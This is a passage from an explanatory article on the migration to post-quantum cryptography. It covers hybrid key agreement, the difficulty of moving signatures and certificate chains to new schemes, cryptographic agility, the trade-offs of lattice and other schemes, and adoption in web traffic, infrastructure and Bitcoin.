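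An eavesdropper who breaks one of the schemes learns one of the two secrets. The other is 256 bits long, and without it, trying to guess the hash function's output is futile. The signature has a separate purpose, so its failure has different consequences.

| What fails | Sessions recorded earlier | New sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve exchange only | Still secret | Still secret |
| ML-KEM only | Still secret, until a quantum computer breaks the other half | The same |
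| Both | Readable | Readable |
| Signature only | Still secret | An attacker can pose as the bank |

If ML-KEM turned out to be worthless, the customer would be as safe as before the upgrade. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested another post-quantum scheme, SIKE, on real web traffic, paired with the elliptic-curve scheme X25519. In 2022 the Belgian researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The test traffic stayed secret because X25519 still protected it.

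A hybrid of this kind protects against an attack on ML-KEM by ordinary computers and against programming mistakes in software that is only a few years old. It does not protect against an attacker who has both a large quantum computer and a working attack on ML-KEM.

The NSA used to discourage hybrids on the grounds that two schemes are more complicated than one. In its December advisory, the agency explains how to configure a hybrid for operators who need one. Valsorda thinks the change shows how much the agency wants people to hurry, because most browsers already support the hybrid but not pure ML-KEM connections. Ivezic reports that NIST had removed another obstacle in October by confirming that products using hybrids can be certified.

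### Why signatures take longer

A recorded signature is of little use to an attacker. Someone who learns in 2035 how to forge the signature a bank's website used in 2026 cannot impersonate the bank in a session that ended nine years earlier. Engineers therefore left signatures until later, but Valsorda now thinks they have become urgent too.

The work is slower because a new signature scheme protects nobody until software stops accepting the old one. Two computers that both support hybrid key agreement benefit from it at once, whatever other computers do. But a browser that accepts both old and new signatures will also accept a forgery of the old kind, so the bank's customers remain exposed even after it installs a certificate that uses the new scheme. Browser makers cannot refuse the old signatures while millions of sites still depend on them.

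Certificates also come in chains. A browser trusts the bank's certificate because a certificate authority signed it, and trusts the authority because its root key came with the browser or the phone. Every link has to change, starting from the root, and an old television or payment terminal may never receive a new root.

The size of the signatures adds to the difficulty. An elliptic-curve signature is usually 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, and opening one web page can involve several signatures.

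The worst case is a device whose maker permanently stored a public key in a chip, so it runs only software signed with the matching secret key. The owner often cannot change the public key, so the NSA tells buyers to ask for quantum-resistant firmware signatures when they buy, even though web engineers are starting with key agreement.

### Being able to change again

Cryptographic agility is engineers' term for the ability to swap schemes easily. Web connections are fairly agile, because the browser and the server begin by comparing lists of the schemes they support. Adding the hybrid took a software update at each end. The permanently stored key makes its scheme hard to swap.

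Agility depends on hardware as well as software. The NSA asks for spare processing power and memory because a device with just enough room for current signatures may not be able to hold future ones. Hurst wants organisations to be able to change schemes again "without an outage", on the assumption that people will keep learning from AI which mathematical problems they can trust.

Cryptographic agility also carries a risk, because a system that supports many schemes may go on supporting bad ones. An agile system is safer only if somebody removes the old options. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many browsers and servers use 512-bit RSA keys, an almost forgotten option left over from American export rules of the 1990s.

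### Should anyone adopt lattices now?

The advice looks odd at first. On 30 November, Anthropic reported less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Two days later, it joined seven other companies in urging the world to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are built on structured lattices.

The reply is that people have to choose among existing schemes. Someone who puts off migrating because of the lattice papers is still using RSA or elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Valsorda even finds the papers reassuring, because they show that the companies have been attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and "this is the best they found." He may be right, though neither company has published how much effort it put into the attacks.

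The advice on key agreement hardly conflicts with the findings, since a hybrid keeps the old protection and adds to it. The advice on signatures is harder to defend this way, because ML-DSA usually replaces the old scheme. Some software does combine the two. Valsorda recommends a new key type in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, that joins ML-DSA to an elliptic-curve signature.

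The stronger objection is that so much depends on one idea. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are the only general-purpose schemes on the NSA's approved list, Valsorda notes, and both use the same family of structured lattices. A big enough improvement to the lattice attack could therefore damage both key agreement and signatures. CIRG's request for more variety addresses this risk, but the alternatives all take up more space. These are the smallest version of each.

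| Scheme | Relies on | Public key (bytes) | Reply or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Structured lattices | 800 | 768 |
| HQC | Error-correcting codes | About 2,200 | About 4,400 |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattices | 9,616 | About 9,700 |
| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting codes | 261,120 | 96 |
| ML-DSA | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

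The first four are for agreeing on keys and the last two for signatures. Classic McEliece is based on a 1978 design, and nearly fifty years of attacks have barely weakened it. Its public key is too large for a browser that connects to a new website every few minutes, but a branch office that always connects to the same head office could store the key once and then send only 96 bytes each time. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 together with ML-KEM and ML-DSA, makes a similar trade-off. Its signatures are large and slow to produce, but they are safe as long as the hash function is, and hash functions have none of the algebraic structure that Anthropic's algorithm exploits.

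The smaller lattice schemes are a good choice for connections that last a few minutes and whose owners can update the software, since they would be easy to replace later. When a key has to last for twenty years in a chip, a safer assumption is worth an extra few kilobytes. The NSA's list already allows hash-based signatures for firmware, so its advice fits the lattice papers best there, where a mistake would be hardest to correct. For everything else, the agency relies on structured lattices remaining secure, and on its agility advice if they don't.

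### What is left to upgrade

About half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handles used post-quantum encryption in December 2025, up from 29% at the start of that year, according to InfoQ (2025). By March 2026 the share had passed 60%. It rose because a handful of browser makers and network companies switched the hybrid on, and few website owners did anything themselves.

The figure comes from the chart in Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, which counts requests that use post-quantum key exchange and leaves out signatures. It covers only connections between visitors and Cloudflare's own network. Cloudflare often fetches the page from another company's server, and that second connection may still use older encryption. Cloudflare began publishing separate measurements for those servers in February, as it announced in *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted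 messaging, and routing security* (2026).

Outside the web there are no comparable figures, and progress is probably much slower. A hospital may keep a scanner for fifteen years. Only the manufacturer can change its software, and a change may need fresh safety approval. Controllers in power stations and water works run continuously, often on processors chosen decades ago for reliability, and their operators dislike restarting them. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure because its operators may lack the money and staff. Keyfactor sells tools for managing certificates, so Hickman has a commercial interest, but few hospital administrators would disagree with him.

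Cryptocurrencies have a different problem because nobody is in charge of them. Bitcoin's developers can write software that accepts post-quantum signatures, but most of the network has to adopt it, and then every owner has to move their coins to a new kind of address. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, the signature and public key for a payment would take 3,732 bytes, compared with about 97 today, so each block would hold far fewer payments.

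Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031* reports a warning from a Coinbase board that quantum computers put 7 million bitcoins at risk, which would be about a third of all bitcoins in existence. The report is second-hand, and the estimate is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Some of those coins belong to people who have died or lost their keys, so nobody can move them to safety. Bitcoin's users will have to decide whether to freeze such coins, which would break the promise that nobody can interfere with another person's money, or leave them for the first person able to steal them.
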